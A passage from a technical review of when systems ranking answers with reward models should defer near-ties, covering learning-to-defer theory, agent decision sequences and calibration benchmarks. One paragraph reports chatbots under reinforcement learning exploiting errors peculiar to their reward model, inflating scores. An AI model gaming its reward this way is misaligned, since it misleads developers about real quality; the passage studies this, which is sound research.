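In all three situations, a small network did better by learning to predict where the second model would improve on the first. Its input was the first model's full list of class probabilities, which can show that a photograph is probably of a dog. A reward margin has no such information, since it can be 0.1 for answers about chemistry or poetry. A rule that uses only the margin can at best learn the recipient's average advantage at each margin, so it needs the prompt as well to send chemistry questions to a chemist. But a rule that uses more information can also overfit, as one of the learned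 rules did when the specialist had seen 8% of the other photographs and its strengths were harder to predict.

Research on training such rules is called learning to defer. In *Predict Responsibly*, Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) compared a model that learned to defer to a particular decision-maker with one that learned to reject cases without considering who would receive them. The first was more accurate at every deferral rate, and the best versions beat both the decision-maker and an ordinary model working alone.

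Mozannar and Sontag argue that the scorer should adapt to the recipient. In their example, an expert is perfect on the larger of two groups of cases, and the model can only separate right from wrong labels with a straight boundary. A model trained alone compromises between the groups and fits neither. Training it jointly with the deferral rule lets it ignore the expert's group and fit the other one. Their method adds an output for "defer" and raises that output on training examples where the expert's recorded decision was right. It therefore needs those recorded decisions, which an ordinary preference dataset doesn't include.

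In *Strategic Decision Support for AI Agents*, Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues (2026) apply similar reasoning to agents that can ask for help. For tasks with checkable answers, they define the value of support as the chance that help would turn a wrong output into a right one. They prove that asking whenever this value exceeds a threshold keeps missed opportunities below a chosen limit with the fewest requests. The agent can learn whether help would have made a difference only by asking, so their algorithm also asks in a small random share of cases below the threshold.

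The value of support counts the mistakes a helper would fix but not the ones it would introduce, so it is best suited to a reliable helper. Suppose a reviewer would correct 20% of an agent's choices between poems and change another 15% from right to wrong, but would correct 10% of its chemistry choices and make none of them wrong. The value of support is higher for the poems, though deferring improves accuracy by only 5 percentage points there and by 10 points on chemistry.

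### When opinion is divided

A near tie may reflect real disagreement, in which case deferring even to a competent recipient can lower accuracy. Suppose 60% of people prefer answer A, and a choice is right if it matches the preference of a person drawn at random. Always choosing A is right 60% of the time. Asking one other person is right only when the two people agree, which happens 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²). If a share p prefers the more popular answer, asking one person lowers the chance of a match by (2p − 1)(1 − p). The loss is greatest, at 12.5 percentage points, when opinion splits 75 to 25.

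| Who decides | Chance of choosing A | Chance of matching a random person |
|---|---|---|
| A scorer that always picks A | 100% | 60% |
| One other person | 60% | 52% |
| The majority of 3 people | 65% | 53% |
| The majority of 11 people | 75% | 55% |
| The majority of 101 people | 98% | 60% |

A panel reduces the loss, but it can't match a random person more than 60% of the time, because the other 40% prefer the other answer. Deferring can still help if the scorer doesn't know which answer is more popular. A scorer that picks A half the time matches a random person 50% of the time, so asking one person adds 2 points and asking a panel of 11 adds 5.

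The result changes if the system asks the person who will receive the answer. That person's choice is right by definition, so Chow's rule applies, and asking is worthwhile whenever the penalty for asking is below 0.4. For the rhyming and unrhymed poems that split readers evenly, asking the user one question raises the chance of a match from 50% to 100%, but asking the same question about "red" and "green" would gain nothing.

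Under a factual standard, one of the answers is correct whatever people think. If A is correct and the panel members judge independently, the chance of choosing A in the table is also the chance of being right. An 11-person panel then does much better than a scorer that is right on 60% of such cases, and is worth using if each opinion costs less than 0.014 times as much as an error. But if A is a popular misconception, a larger panel is more likely to be wrong, and the system needs an expert or a reference work instead.

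### Ranking with ties

Chow's rule needs a value for c, which can be hard to estimate. An organisation is more likely to know how many cases its reviewers can handle. In *Bounded-Abstention Pairwise Learning to Rank*, Ferrara, Pugnana and colleagues (2025) treat that limit as fixed and prove that the best choice is to abstain on the pairs with the highest chance of error until the limit is reached, picking at random among pairs with equal risk at the cut-off. The cut-off depends on how the estimated risks are distributed, so a sample of unlabelled pairs is enough to find it. Guaranteeing a particular error rate is harder and requires labelled data.

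With two possible outcomes, sorting pairs by risk is the same as sorting them by the size of the margin. Ferrara and colleagues also let the system predict a tie, which changes the order. The table below uses the Rao-Kupper model with the setting from the previous section, where equally good answers tie half the time.

| Margin | A wins | Tie | B wins | Chance that the best guess is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
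| 0 | 0.250 | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0.500 |
| 0.85 | 0.438 | 0.437 | 0.125 | 0.562 |
| 2 | 0.711 | 0.246 | 0.043 | 0.289 |

The riskiest margin is about 0.85, where a tie and a narrow win are equally likely. The risk is lower when the scores are exactly equal, because "tie" is then a reasonable prediction.

A system that has to return one of two answers faces a different problem, since either answer is acceptable if people consider them tied. Choosing A is then wrong only if B would win. Setting the Rao-Kupper probability of that outcome equal to c moves the threshold to

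|m| < ln((1 − c) / c) − α,

where α is the tie parameter. With c at 0.1 and α at 1.10, the system should defer below a margin of 1.10 instead of 2.20. Treating ties as harmless halves the threshold in this example.

Ferrara and colleagues tested their method on four collections of search results, using scores from ordinary search-ranking models instead of reward models. They compared three measures of uncertainty: the probability of the likeliest outcome, the gap between the two likeliest outcomes (which they call the margin), and entropy, which measures how evenly probability is spread over the three outcomes. Abstaining based on either of the first two improved accuracy on the remaining pairs as coverage fell from 99% to 70%. With probabilities from the Bradley-Terry model with ties, abstaining based on entropy did worse than abstaining at random.

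The three measures agree with only two outcomes but can disagree with three. For example, probabilities of 0.50, 0.25 and 0.25 have a lower maximum than 0.55, 0.40 and 0.05, but a wider gap between the top two. The share of ties among the pairs the system decided hardly changed with coverage, so the gains didn't come from avoiding ties. The study assumes that whoever receives an undecided pair can order it correctly. The divided-opinion example shows that this is a strong assumption.

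In *Ranking with Abstention*, Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2023) propose abstaining when two inputs are similar, whatever their scores, because many models can only give similar inputs similar scores. If a linear model's weights have size at most W, two inputs a distance γ apart can differ in score by at most W·γ. The model may therefore give nearly the same score to two accounts of a presidential election that differ only in the number of electors, even though one is plainly wrong. They show that without abstention, a low training loss guarantees little about such a model's ranking errors. If the system abstains on pairs within a distance γ, they can prove a guarantee, but it weakens as γ shrinks.

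Similarity was a weak signal of ranking errors in their experiment on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. Without abstention, the model ranked 8.33% of pairs wrongly. Their reported losses at different abstention penalties imply that, with a distance threshold of 0.7, the model abstained on about 7% of pairs and would have ranked about 11% of those wrongly. Abstaining lowered the total loss only slightly, to 8.25%, when the penalty for it was a tenth of the penalty for an error, and raised the loss to 9.73% when it was three tenths.

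### The chance of an error and its cost

So far every error has counted the same, but choosing the slightly worse of two good poems does little harm. *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers* (Franc, Průša and Voráček, 2023) gives the more general form of Chow's rule, which is to abstain when the expected loss from deciding exceeds the loss from abstaining. To see how much this can matter in the noise model, suppose that the loss from choosing the worse answer equals the true gap in quality, and that typical gaps have a standard deviation of 1.

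| Standard deviation of the error in the margin | Chance of a wrong choice at margin 0 | Expected loss at margin 0 | Expected loss at margin 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 50% | 0.04 | 0.00 |
| 0.5 | 50% | 0.18 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.28 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 50% | 0.38 | 0.33 |

At a margin of zero, the choice is a coin toss in every row, but the expected loss is almost ten times as large in the last row as in the first. If the scores are accurate, a small margin means a small true gap, so a wrong choice loses little. With a deferral cost of 0.1, the system in the first row should never defer, even to a perfect recipient. If the scores are mostly noise, the true gap could be large in either direction, and deferring is worthwhile at a margin of 1 as well as at zero. The case for deferring on a near tie is much stronger when the scores are noisy than when the answers are about equally good.

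Some mistakes are also worse than others. For example, an agent may have to choose between deleting a folder and archiving it, where a mistaken deletion has a loss of 100 and needless archiving has a loss of 1. If a scorer gives deletion a calibrated margin of 3, deletion has a 95.3% probability of being correct. Deleting then has an expected loss of 4.7 and archiving has an expected loss of 0.95, so the agent should archive the folder despite the wide margin. Without the option to defer, deletion is better only above a margin of ln(100 / 1), or 4.6.

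Now suppose the agent can ask the user, who knows the answer, for a penalty of 0.5. It should archive if the margin favours archiving, delete if the margin favours deletion by more than 5.3, and ask otherwise. The range in which it should ask is no longer centred on zero, so a rule that defers on small margins in either direction would ask needlessly about some folders and delete others that it should ask about.

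Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, compare opening the wrong file, which is easy to undo, with sending an email to the wrong recipient. The two mistakes may be equally likely but call for different amounts of caution. Lin and colleagues recommend estimating the intervention advantage, which is the expected value of stepping in now minus the expected value of letting the agent continue. A threshold on the chance of failure is the best rule only if this advantage always rises with that chance. It may not if, for instance, the agent is likely to fail because it has already sent the email, which stepping in can no longer prevent.

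### Sequences of decisions

Small error rates and small deferral rates both add up over a long task. An agent that gets each step right 98% of the time completes 50 steps without an error in 36% of runs (0.98^50). If it defers on 5% of steps, 92% of runs have at least one interruption, and the average run has 2.5. To limit interruptions to one run in five, it would have to defer on fewer than one step in 200.

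The benefit of these interruptions depends on how well the agent's signal separates its right steps from its wrong ones. Suppose the recipient is always right and the agent defers on 5% of steps. If it picks those steps at random, the share of runs without an error rises only from 36% to 38%. If those steps contain half of its errors, the share rises to 61%, and if they contain all of them, every run succeeds.

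The best threshold also changes during a run. Suppose a successful run is worth 1, each deferral subtracts 0.02, and any error ruins the run. At the last step, the agent should defer if its chance of error is above 2%. At the first step, the run has only a 37% chance of getting through the other 49 steps without an error, so preventing an error is worth less and the threshold is 5.4%. This calculation leaves out the time an agent wastes after an early mistake and any harm it does along the way, which are both reasons to defer at a lower chance of error.

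These calculations assume that the chance of an error is the same at every step, whatever happened before. Lin and colleagues point out that multiplying average step reliabilities can give the wrong result even if each average is accurate. If two steps each succeed half the time, the product is 25%, but the chance that both succeed is 50% if they always succeed together and zero if one succeeds only when the other fails. An exact calculation multiplies each step's chance of success given that all earlier steps succeeded.

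When errors cluster in difficult runs, more of the other runs succeed. If half of an agent's tasks are easy, with 99.9% reliability per step, and half are hard, with 96.1%, the average per step is still 98%, but 54% of 50-step runs succeed instead of 36%. Lin and colleagues found this clustering in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks, where multiplying average step reliabilities underestimated success beyond the first few steps. Agents can also retry a failed command or correct an earlier mistake, in which case one bad step doesn't ruin the run.

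Lin and colleagues describe deferral during a task as an optimal stopping problem. By waiting, the agent may learn whether it needs help, but an irreversible action in the meantime can make help useless. The agent with the folder could list the files before asking the user, since listing them changes nothing, but it would have to ask before deleting any.

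## Benchmark measurements of accuracy at different margins

A margin threshold works as intended only if someone has measured how often the reward model is right at each margin. Most reward-model benchmarks report one accuracy figure across all margins, so the evidence comes from fairly few papers.

### Anthropic's measurements

Bai and colleagues published an early calibration curve for reward-model margins in 2022. They normally kept 5% of their comparisons for testing, but for this measurement they kept 35% of about 140,000. With a sample that large, the curve's close fit to the Bradley-Terry formula on helpfulness data is good evidence that margins can be read as probabilities when new comparisons resemble the training data. Models trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness were slightly underconfident, so a threshold taken from the formula would make them defer a little more than necessary.

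Bai and colleagues measured accuracy on comparisons in which both responses scored above a minimum, and found that accuracy fell as they raised the minimum. They suggest that this happened because good responses are harder to tell apart, were rare in the training data, and have scores that lie closer together. Closer scores would lower accuracy even in a perfectly calibrated model, whose average confidence would fall by the same amount. The drop therefore doesn't prove that the margins had become misleading.

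Responses from better chatbots are also harder to compare. The final reward model was right on 74% of comparisons between responses from Anthropic's first chatbot. Its accuracy fell to 70% when an earlier reward model had picked each response as the best of several drafts, usually 16, and to 67% when the responses came from chatbots trained with reinforcement learning. If margins shrink along with accuracy, a developer who sets a threshold early can expect to defer more cases as the drafts improve.

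On a separate set of comparisons that tested helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, the reward model was right 86% of the time, against a reported human average of 75%. In three of its errors, it preferred the wrong answer by a wide margin. Each time, the better answer admitted ignorance, and the worse one was thorough and well written but misleading, such as an account of US elections that gave the wrong number of electors. An agent that defers only on small margins would not have deferred on any of the three.

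### Scores after reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning repeatedly adjusts a chatbot so that its responses get higher scores from a reward model. If the reward model overrates some kind of response, the chatbot learns to produce more of it. To measure this, Bai and colleagues split their comparisons in half and trained a separate reward model on each half. They then trained a chatbot using the first reward model and scored its responses with both.

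The two models agreed until the chatbot had trained on about 150,000 samples. After that, the first model's average score exceeded the second's, which suggests that the chatbot was exploiting errors peculiar to the first model. Larger reward models were more robust to this. For example, suppose the first model scores the trained chatbot's response 3 points above the original chatbot's, and the second scores it 2 points above. The first margin implies that 95% of people would prefer the new response, and the second implies 88%. The true figure could be lower than both, because both reward models learned from the same crowdworkers and may share some errors.

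Crowdworkers' choices confirmed that the reward scores had become too optimistic. When crowdworkers compared versions of the chatbot from different points in training, they favored the later versions by much less than the scores predicted. Bai and colleagues tested whether the reward model had ranked the responses correctly but made the margins too wide. They had the model pick a winner in each of the crowdworkers' comparisons and estimated the later versions' lead from those picks alone, ignoring the size of the margins. This changed the estimate little, so rescaling the margins would not have solved the problem.

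Much of the discrepancy arose because the conversations differed. The predictions used single responses to conversations that other models had written, while in the crowdworkers' test the chatbots being compared had also written every earlier reply. Bai and colleagues also doubted that wide margins add up as they should under the Bradley-Terry model. If A leads B by 2 and B leads C by 2, they would expect A's real lead over C to be less than 4, even if both smaller margins are calibrated.

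These results matter for an agent that drafts several answers and defers when the top two scores are close. If the agent was trained against the same reward model that now scores its drafts, the scores are likely to be inflated where it learned to exploit that model's weaknesses. A reward model not used in training would be safer, though it may share some of the same weaknesses.

### Accuracy by strength of preference

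Anthropic discarded the comparisons that people found closest, but Meta kept them. In *LLAMA 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023), annotators chose between two responses and rated the chosen one as significantly better, better, slightly better, or negligibly better (which included being unsure). Meta collected more than 1.4 million comparisons and trained one reward model for helpfulness and another for safety. The table gives each model's percentage accuracy on comparisons held back from training.

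| Reward model | Test comparisons | Significantly better | Better | Slightly better | Negligibly better or unsure | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | Helpfulness | 80.7 | 67.5 | 60.9 | 54.7 | 63.2 |
| Safety | Safety | 94.3 | 76.3 | 65.7 | 55.3 | 64.5 |
| Helpfulness | Safety | 89.9 | 73.2 | 63.8 | 54.5 | 62.8 |
| Safety | Helpfulness | 64.6 | 57.5 | 53.8 | 52.2 | 56.2 |

The columns group comparisons by how strongly a person preferred the chosen response, not by the reward model's margin. When people could barely choose, the reward models were only slightly more accurate than chance. The models may have missed subtle differences, or people may have had almost no shared preference to predict. If people split 55 to 45 on such a pair, no model can match their choices more than 55% of the time, and deferring to another annotator would lower accuracy.

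The safety model's accuracy averaged 64.5%, but it was much higher when only the chosen response was safe. The model was right on 94.3% of those pairs, which made up 18% of Meta's safety data. It was right on 56.9% of pairs in which both responses were safe and 59.9% of pairs in which both were unsafe. A small safety margin between two safe responses may be correct, because neither is safer than the other. A system with both reward models could then use the helpfulness score to choose a response before it asks a person.

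Near ties also became more common as Meta's chatbot improved. The share of comparisons that annotators rated "negligibly better" or "unsure" rose sharply over the 14 weekly batches, and the share rated "significantly better" fell.

### Training margins to reflect strength

Touvron and colleagues tried to teach the reward model how strongly people felt. They changed the training loss for each comparison to

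−log σ(score of chosen response − score of rejected response − k),

where σ is the logistic function and k depends on the annotator's rating. In the smaller version, k was 1 for significantly better, 2/3 for better, 1/3 for slightly better and 0 for negligibly better. In the larger version, the values were 3, 2, 1 and 0. The chosen response now has to lead by k to get the penalty that the ordinary loss gives an exact tie.

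| Added term | Significantly better | Better | Slightly better | Negligibly better or unsure | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.1 | 66.9 | 59.8 | 54.5 | 62.5 |
| Smaller | 80.4 | 67.3 | 60.4 | 55.0 | 63.0 |
| Larger | 80.7 | 67.5 | 60.5 | 54.3 | 62.9 |

The larger term raised accuracy by 1.6 percentage points on the clearest comparisons. On the closest ones, the three versions were within 0.7 points of each other, a difference that could easily be chance. The term is therefore not much help with near ties, and it makes other margins harder to interpret.

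Suppose 80% of annotators choose A, 20% choose B, and all rate their choice as "better". The ordinary loss is lowest at a margin of 1.39, which the Bradley-Terry formula converts back to 80%. With the smaller added term, the loss is lowest at a margin of 1.87, which converts to 87%. With the larger one, it is lowest at 3.11, which converts to 96%. Comparisons rated negligibly better have no added term, so their best margins stay the same, and no single scaling factor can correct both kinds of comparison.

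Touvron and colleagues also found that the added term pushed scores towards two clusters, one high and one low, and that the larger term did so more strongly. The margin is small between two responses in the same cluster and wide between two in different clusters, so fewer margins fall in between. The researchers saw this as a reason to work more on calibrating rewards, since reinforcement learning can be sensitive to the distribution of scores. Meta dropped the term for Llama 3.

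### A threshold that keeps half the comparisons

*WILDREWARD* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tests deferring on small margins more directly. The researchers trained their reward model, WildReward, on real conversations with chatbots instead of preference pairs. Another language model sorted users' follow-up messages into categories, from explicit rejection of the previous response (1) to explicit satisfaction (4). After dropping unclear cases, the researchers had about 186,000 labelled responses. WildReward's score is the average of the category numbers, weighted by the probability it gives each category, so scores lie between 1 and 4 and no margin can exceed 3.

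The calibration test used the normal level of RM-Bench, a benchmark in which each prompt has a right and a wrong answer. Half of the comparisons were used to fit Platt scaling, which converts margins into probabilities, and the other half to check the result. The expected calibration error (ECE) was 2.76%, against 8.81% for ArmoRM, a reward model from 2024. However, a signal that cannot separate correct judgments from incorrect ones can also have a low ECE after rescaling, so the effect of a margin threshold is more informative.

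When Peng and colleagues kept only the comparisons with a margin above 0.2, about half remained, and accuracy on those was 87%. Accuracy on the other half can be calculated from the overall accuracy. WildReward has versions with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters, and the description of the test does not specify which one it used.

| Size | All comparisons | Margin above 0.2 | Margin below 0.2 (calculated) |
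|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 77.0% | 87% | 67% |
| 8 billion | 78.4% | 87% | 70% |

The calculation assumes that exactly half the comparisons remained. If the share was between 45% and 55%, the figure for the smaller model would be between 65% and 69%.

The threshold cut the error rate from 22–23% to 13% on the comparisons it decided, but left half of all comparisons undecided. WildReward was still right on about two thirds of the undecided half, so deferring them improves accuracy only if the recipient is right more often than that. If the recipient never makes a mistake, deferring the whole half is worthwhile when the penalty for each deferral is less than about 0.3 times the penalty for an error.

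The Bradley-Terry formula would have badly underestimated the reward model's accuracy on these near ties. It converts margins between 0 and 0.2 to probabilities between 50% and 55%, but the model was right on 67% or 70% of these comparisons. There was no reason to expect the formula to fit, since WildReward was not trained on the Bradley-Terry loss. Its margins were still informative, but on a different scale.

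WildReward's scores may also be more useful when there is only one answer to judge. Peng and colleagues took 948 responses from different conversations and tested how well each reward model's scores separated those users had liked from those they had disliked. WildReward did significantly better than models trained on preference pairs, whose scores aren't comparable across prompts. But it had an advantage because the test labels came from almost the same procedure as its training labels.

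### Wide margins caused by style

RM-Bench also has a hard level, which tests whether superficial cues such as length and irrelevant style mislead reward models. Several models from 2024 scored below 50% on this hard level, though they did very well on RewardBench, an older benchmark of better and worse answers. Peng and colleagues report the figures below as percentages.

| Reward model | RewardBench | RM-Bench normal | RM-Bench hard |
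|---|---|---|---|
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | 95.1 | 80.0 | 54.0 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 94.3 | 71.9 | 42.1 |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B | 93.9 | 76.5 | 47.8 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 93.1 | 74.2 | 49.3 |
| WildReward-8B | 86.0 | 78.4 | 69.7 |

Random guessing would score about 50%. The Skywork model based on Gemma scored 42.1%, so something other than the content led it to the wrong answer more often than the content led it to the right one.

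This kind of bias affects wide margins more than narrow ones. The benchmark results give only accuracy, but a simple model illustrates the effect. Suppose the right answer's lead over the wrong one is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. To reproduce the Gemma-based model's accuracy, the average lead must be 0.58 on the normal level and −0.20 on the hard level. If the average lead is μ, the chance that the higher-scored answer is right at a margin of size |m| is

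1 / (1 + e^(−2μ|m|)).

| Margin | Chance of being right, normal level | Chance of being right, hard level |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 53% | 49% |
| 0.5 | 64% | 45% |
| 1 | 76% | 40% |
| 2 | 91% | 31% |

At a margin of 0.1, accuracy is close to chance on both the normal and hard levels. At a margin of 2, the same reward model would be right 91% of the time on the normal level and 31% on the hard level. Deferring below a margin of 1 on the hard level would lower accuracy on the remaining comparisons from 42% to 35%, because those are the cases where style had the most influence. Probabilities fitted to the normal level would not predict this drop.

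RM-Bench's hard comparisons are deliberately difficult, and their accuracy figures don't measure how often such pairs occur in ordinary use. WildReward's 69.7% suggests that newer reward models may also be less easily swayed, but its low ECE applies only to the normal level. If the 8-billion-parameter version's margins were distributed the same way on both levels, its rescaled probabilities would be about 9 percentage points too high on the hard level.

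### Newer reliability diagrams

A reliability diagram plots observed frequencies against predicted probabilities, so a calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal. *RewardUQ* includes diagrams for reward models built on language models with 0.6 billion and 4 billion parameters. The researchers trained the reward models on about 62,000 comparisons from the UltraFeedback dataset and tested them on RewardBench. They compared four ways of estimating uncertainty in the scores, and all four had an expected calibration error (ECE) below 0.1. They had chosen settings that kept the ECE within 0.05 on UltraFeedback.

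RewardBench pairs a better answer with a worse one, but the smaller model's probabilities clustered around 50%, so many of its small margins must come from its inability to distinguish the answers. It was slightly overconfident on the comparisons where it was more confident. Larger models brought diminishing returns on a score that combined accuracy with confidence, which the researchers attribute to the larger models' greater overconfidence.

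Because *RewardUQ* counts each comparison in both orders, its diagrams can hide errors on near ties. A prediction of 52% also appears as one of 48%, and if the number of equally wide bins is odd, they can both fall in the middle bin. One copy counts as a win and the other as a loss, so the average prediction and the observed frequency in that bin are both 50%. The bin looks perfectly calibrated even if the model ranked every near tie wrongly. With 15 bins, the middle bin would contain every comparison with a margin below 0.13.

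*Calibrated Preference Learning* covers a wider range of models on RewardBench 2, where a reward model picks the best of four answers. The paper calculates each answer's probability of being best by raising e to the power of each score, then dividing that answer's result by the sum of all four. An answer that leads each of the other three by 1 point has a 47.5% chance of being best, although it has a 73% chance of beating any one of them. Calibration on these four-way choices therefore does not directly measure calibration on pairs, and the paper proves that in general neither guarantees the other.

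More accurate reward models also tended to be better calibrated, but the correlation was imperfect. Calibration correlated most strongly with accuracy on safety and on noticing off-topic answers, and least with accuracy on mathematics and precise instructions. The researchers suggest that answers can be safe or on-topic to different degrees, while one small slip can make a mathematical answer entirely wrong. For an engineer who needs a calibrated scorer for checkable work, the model with the best mathematics results may not be the best calibrated.

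*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* reports a large improvement on RewardBench. A baseline language model with 32 billion parameters had an accuracy of 69.6% and an ECE of 26.7%. The paper's own reward model of the same size had an accuracy of 81.0% and an ECE of 10.6%, and further fine-tuning changed these to 90.9% and 5.2%. These figures measure how well the model assigned answers to three levels of quality (bad, normal and good), not how often it was right at a given margin. The 5.2% ECE is therefore not comparable with WildReward's 2.76%, which is for pairs after rescaling, or with the figures in *RewardUQ*, which are for pairs without rescaling.

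### Differences between prompts

All of these results average over many prompts, but the same margin can mean different things for different prompts. In *InfAlign*, Balashankar, Sun and colleagues (2025) picked ten prompts at random from Anthropic's helpfulness data and had a language model write 100 responses to each. They plotted each response's reward score against its rank among the 100. On most prompts, the points fell well away from the straight line they were looking for, by amounts that varied between prompts.

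Balashankar and colleagues use "calibrated" to mean that a response's score equals the share of the language model's responses that it beats, so the best response should score about 1 and the median response about 0.5. This differs from calibration of the margin, because scores between 0 and 1 differ by at most 1, which limits the Bradley-Terry probability to about 73%. Their experiment used a small sample of ten prompts. It shows that the same margin can separate two neighbouring responses on one prompt and span much of the ranking on another, but it does not measure how often the reward model was right at a given margin.

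How widely a reward model's scores vary on a prompt affects how often a fixed threshold leads to deferral. Suppose the scores on one prompt are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.5, and those on another with a standard deviation of 2. If a system compares two random responses and defers when the margin is below 0.5, it will defer on 52% of pairs for the first prompt and 14% for the second. Deferring so often on the first prompt could be sensible if it asks for a colour of the rainbow, since the answers are close in quality. It would be a mistake if the reward model's scores vary less only because the subject is unfamiliar.

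Balashankar and colleagues replace each score with the response's rank, on a scale from 0 to 1, among sampled responses to the same prompt. This preserves the order of the responses and removes the effect of any distortion that stretches or squeezes the scores. Using the ranks helped when training a language model, but they are a poor basis for deferral. A system that defers whenever two responses are less than 0.2 apart in rank will defer on 36% of random pairs for every prompt, whether the responses differ greatly or hardly at all.

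### Why thresholds do not transfer

A margin threshold chosen for one reward model can be far too high or too low for another. For a calibrated Bradley-Terry model, a threshold of 0.2 excludes only comparisons where the model has less than a 55% chance of being right. For WildReward, the same threshold excluded half of the comparisons, and the model was right on 87% of the rest.

Two models trained on the same data can differ just as much. If a wrong choice is ten times as bad as a deferral and the recipient is always right, a calibrated model should defer when its margin is below 2.20. In the example based on Meta's loss, a pair on which 80% of annotators agree has a margin of 1.39 with the ordinary loss and 3.11 with the larger added term. The model trained with the ordinary loss would correctly defer, while the one trained with the larger term would choose.

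Bai and colleagues subtracted each reward model's average score before comparing models, but this doesn't change the margins, so it can't make a threshold chosen for one model work for another. An engineer could instead divide each model's margins by their standard deviation, or set each model's threshold so that the system decides half of its cases. Either method would make the rates of deferral more similar, but the accuracy of the accepted choices could still differ greatly. For example, a model that assigned scores at random would be right on 50% of the cases it decided.

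Choosing the threshold using labelled comparisons from the system's own work is more reliable. If accuracy above the threshold is about 87%, an engineer needs roughly 480 accepted comparisons to estimate it to within 3 percentage points with 95% confidence. At 50% coverage, the engineer would have to label about 960 comparisons in total. They would have to repeat this after replacing the reward model, and probably after substantially improving the chatbot, since the results from Anthropic and Meta show that better drafts are harder to rank.

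### Benchmarks with clear winners

Benchmark labels are a poor substitute, because most benchmarks contain only pairs with a definite winner. RewardBench and RM-Bench label one answer in each pair as the right choice. RewardBench 2 has a set of prompts with several equally good answers, but *Calibrated Preference Learning* leaves out those prompts because they do not fit a test of picking the single best answer. On these tests, a small margin always means that the reward model failed to detect a difference that the benchmark's creators considered real.

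In ordinary use, some small margins will come from answers that are equally good. Suppose WildReward also had to compare pairs of equally good answers, as many as there were benchmark pairs with margins below 0.2, and that all the new pairs had margins below 0.2 too. The share of comparisons it deferred would rise from half to two thirds. If people chose at random between the answers in the new pairs, the model's agreement with people below the threshold would fall from 67–70% to about 59–60%. Reviewers would spend time on the extra deferrals but have no errors to correct in them.

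Benchmarks with clear winners also cannot penalise a reward model for giving different scores to equally good answers. When asked to name a colour of the rainbow, a model could score "red" five points above "green" and still have perfect accuracy on RM-Bench. Meta's comparisons rated "negligibly better or unsure" are closer to real ties, but Touvron and colleagues report only the reward models' accuracy on them, not whether the margins were narrow.

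## Tests with answers that are equally good

The Ties subset of RewardBench 2 tests how reward models score equally good answers. Its 102 prompts include a request to name a color of the rainbow, which has seven correct answers and many wrong ones. Malik and colleagues wrote the prompts with some help from AI models and checked the answers by hand. A good reward model should score every right answer above every wrong one, without strongly preferring one right answer to another.

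A prompt passes for accuracy if its lowest-scoring right answer scores higher than its highest-scoring wrong one. It passes for margin if the gap between those two scores is larger than the gap between the highest and lowest scores among the right answers. The final score is 0.6 times the share of prompts that pass for accuracy plus 0.4 times the share that pass for margin.

Suppose a reward model gives "red" 5.0, "green" 4.6, "indigo" 4.1 and the wrong answer "pink" 3.5. It passes on accuracy but fails on margin, because the lowest right answer is only 0.6 above the wrong one, while the right answers are spread over 0.9. A model that did this on every prompt would score 60. The margin test is relative, so a model can pass with right answers 5 points apart if the highest wrong answer is 6 points below the lowest right one. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, that 5-point margin would still mean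 a 99% preference for one right answer over another.

Malik and colleagues published these scores in 2025:

| Model | Type | RewardBench 2 average | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMUnit (Llama 3.1 70B) | LLM judge | 80.5 | 90.6 |
| Their own reward model (Llama 3.1 70B) | Reward model | 76.1 | 88.3 |
| Claude Opus 4 | LLM judge | 76.5 | 83.7 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 (Llama 3.1 8B) | Reward model | 84.1 | 81.2 |
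| Gemini 2.5 Pro | LLM judge | 79.5 | 81.1 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 (Qwen3 4B) | Reward model | 75.5 | 67.4 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | LLM judge | 75.4 | 67.2 |

The model with the best average is only middling on Ties. Training data can affect Ties scores a lot. The team's best reward model built on Qwen 2.5 7B scored 62.4 with one preference dataset, 56.0 with another, and 87.6 with both.

*Discretizing Reward Models* (Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues, June 2026) reports more recent scores for four widely used reward models on the subset, with separate scores for the two tests.

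| Reward model | Passed for accuracy | Passed for margin | Ties score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork V1 | 99.0% | 52.0% | 80.2 |
| Skywork V2 | 88.2% | 46.1% | 71.4 |
| GRM | 83.3% | 44.1% | 67.7 |
| ArmoRM | 68.6% | 20.6% | 49.4 |

Skywork V1 ranked right answers above wrong ones on nearly every prompt. But on about half of the prompts, its scores for the right answers differed from each other by at least as much as they differed from the nearest wrong answer's score.

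### Winners at Wimbledon

Viswanathan and colleagues illustrate the problem with the prompt "Name a winner at Wimbledon 2019". Skywork V1 gave −1.3 to Novak Djokovic, the men's singles champion. The women's doubles champions, Barbora Strýcová and Hsieh Su-wei, got −1.7 and −8.2, and the men's doubles champions, Juan Sebastián Cabal and Robert Farah, got −15.4 and −19.3. Jack Sock and Martina Hingis, both wrong answers, got −18.8 and −21.9, so Sock scored higher than Farah, a correct answer.

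Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the 18-point margin between Djokovic and Farah implies that people would almost certainly prefer "Djokovic". That prediction could be accurate if most people would rather hear about a singles champion. Viswanathan and colleagues argue that such preferences come from personal context or bias, not from any real difference in quality.

A system that deferred on margins below 3 would defer on Farah against Sock, where the order is wrong and the margin is 0.5. It would also defer on Djokovic against Strýcová, where either answer will do. But it would miss most of the true ties, because their margins are 3 or more.

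To measure both kinds of mistake, Viswanathan and colleagues choose a tolerance ε and count any margin up to ε as a tie. They define

discriminative ability = P(score of A − score of B > ε, given that A is better),

specificity = P(|score of A − score of B| ≤ ε, given that A and B are equally good).

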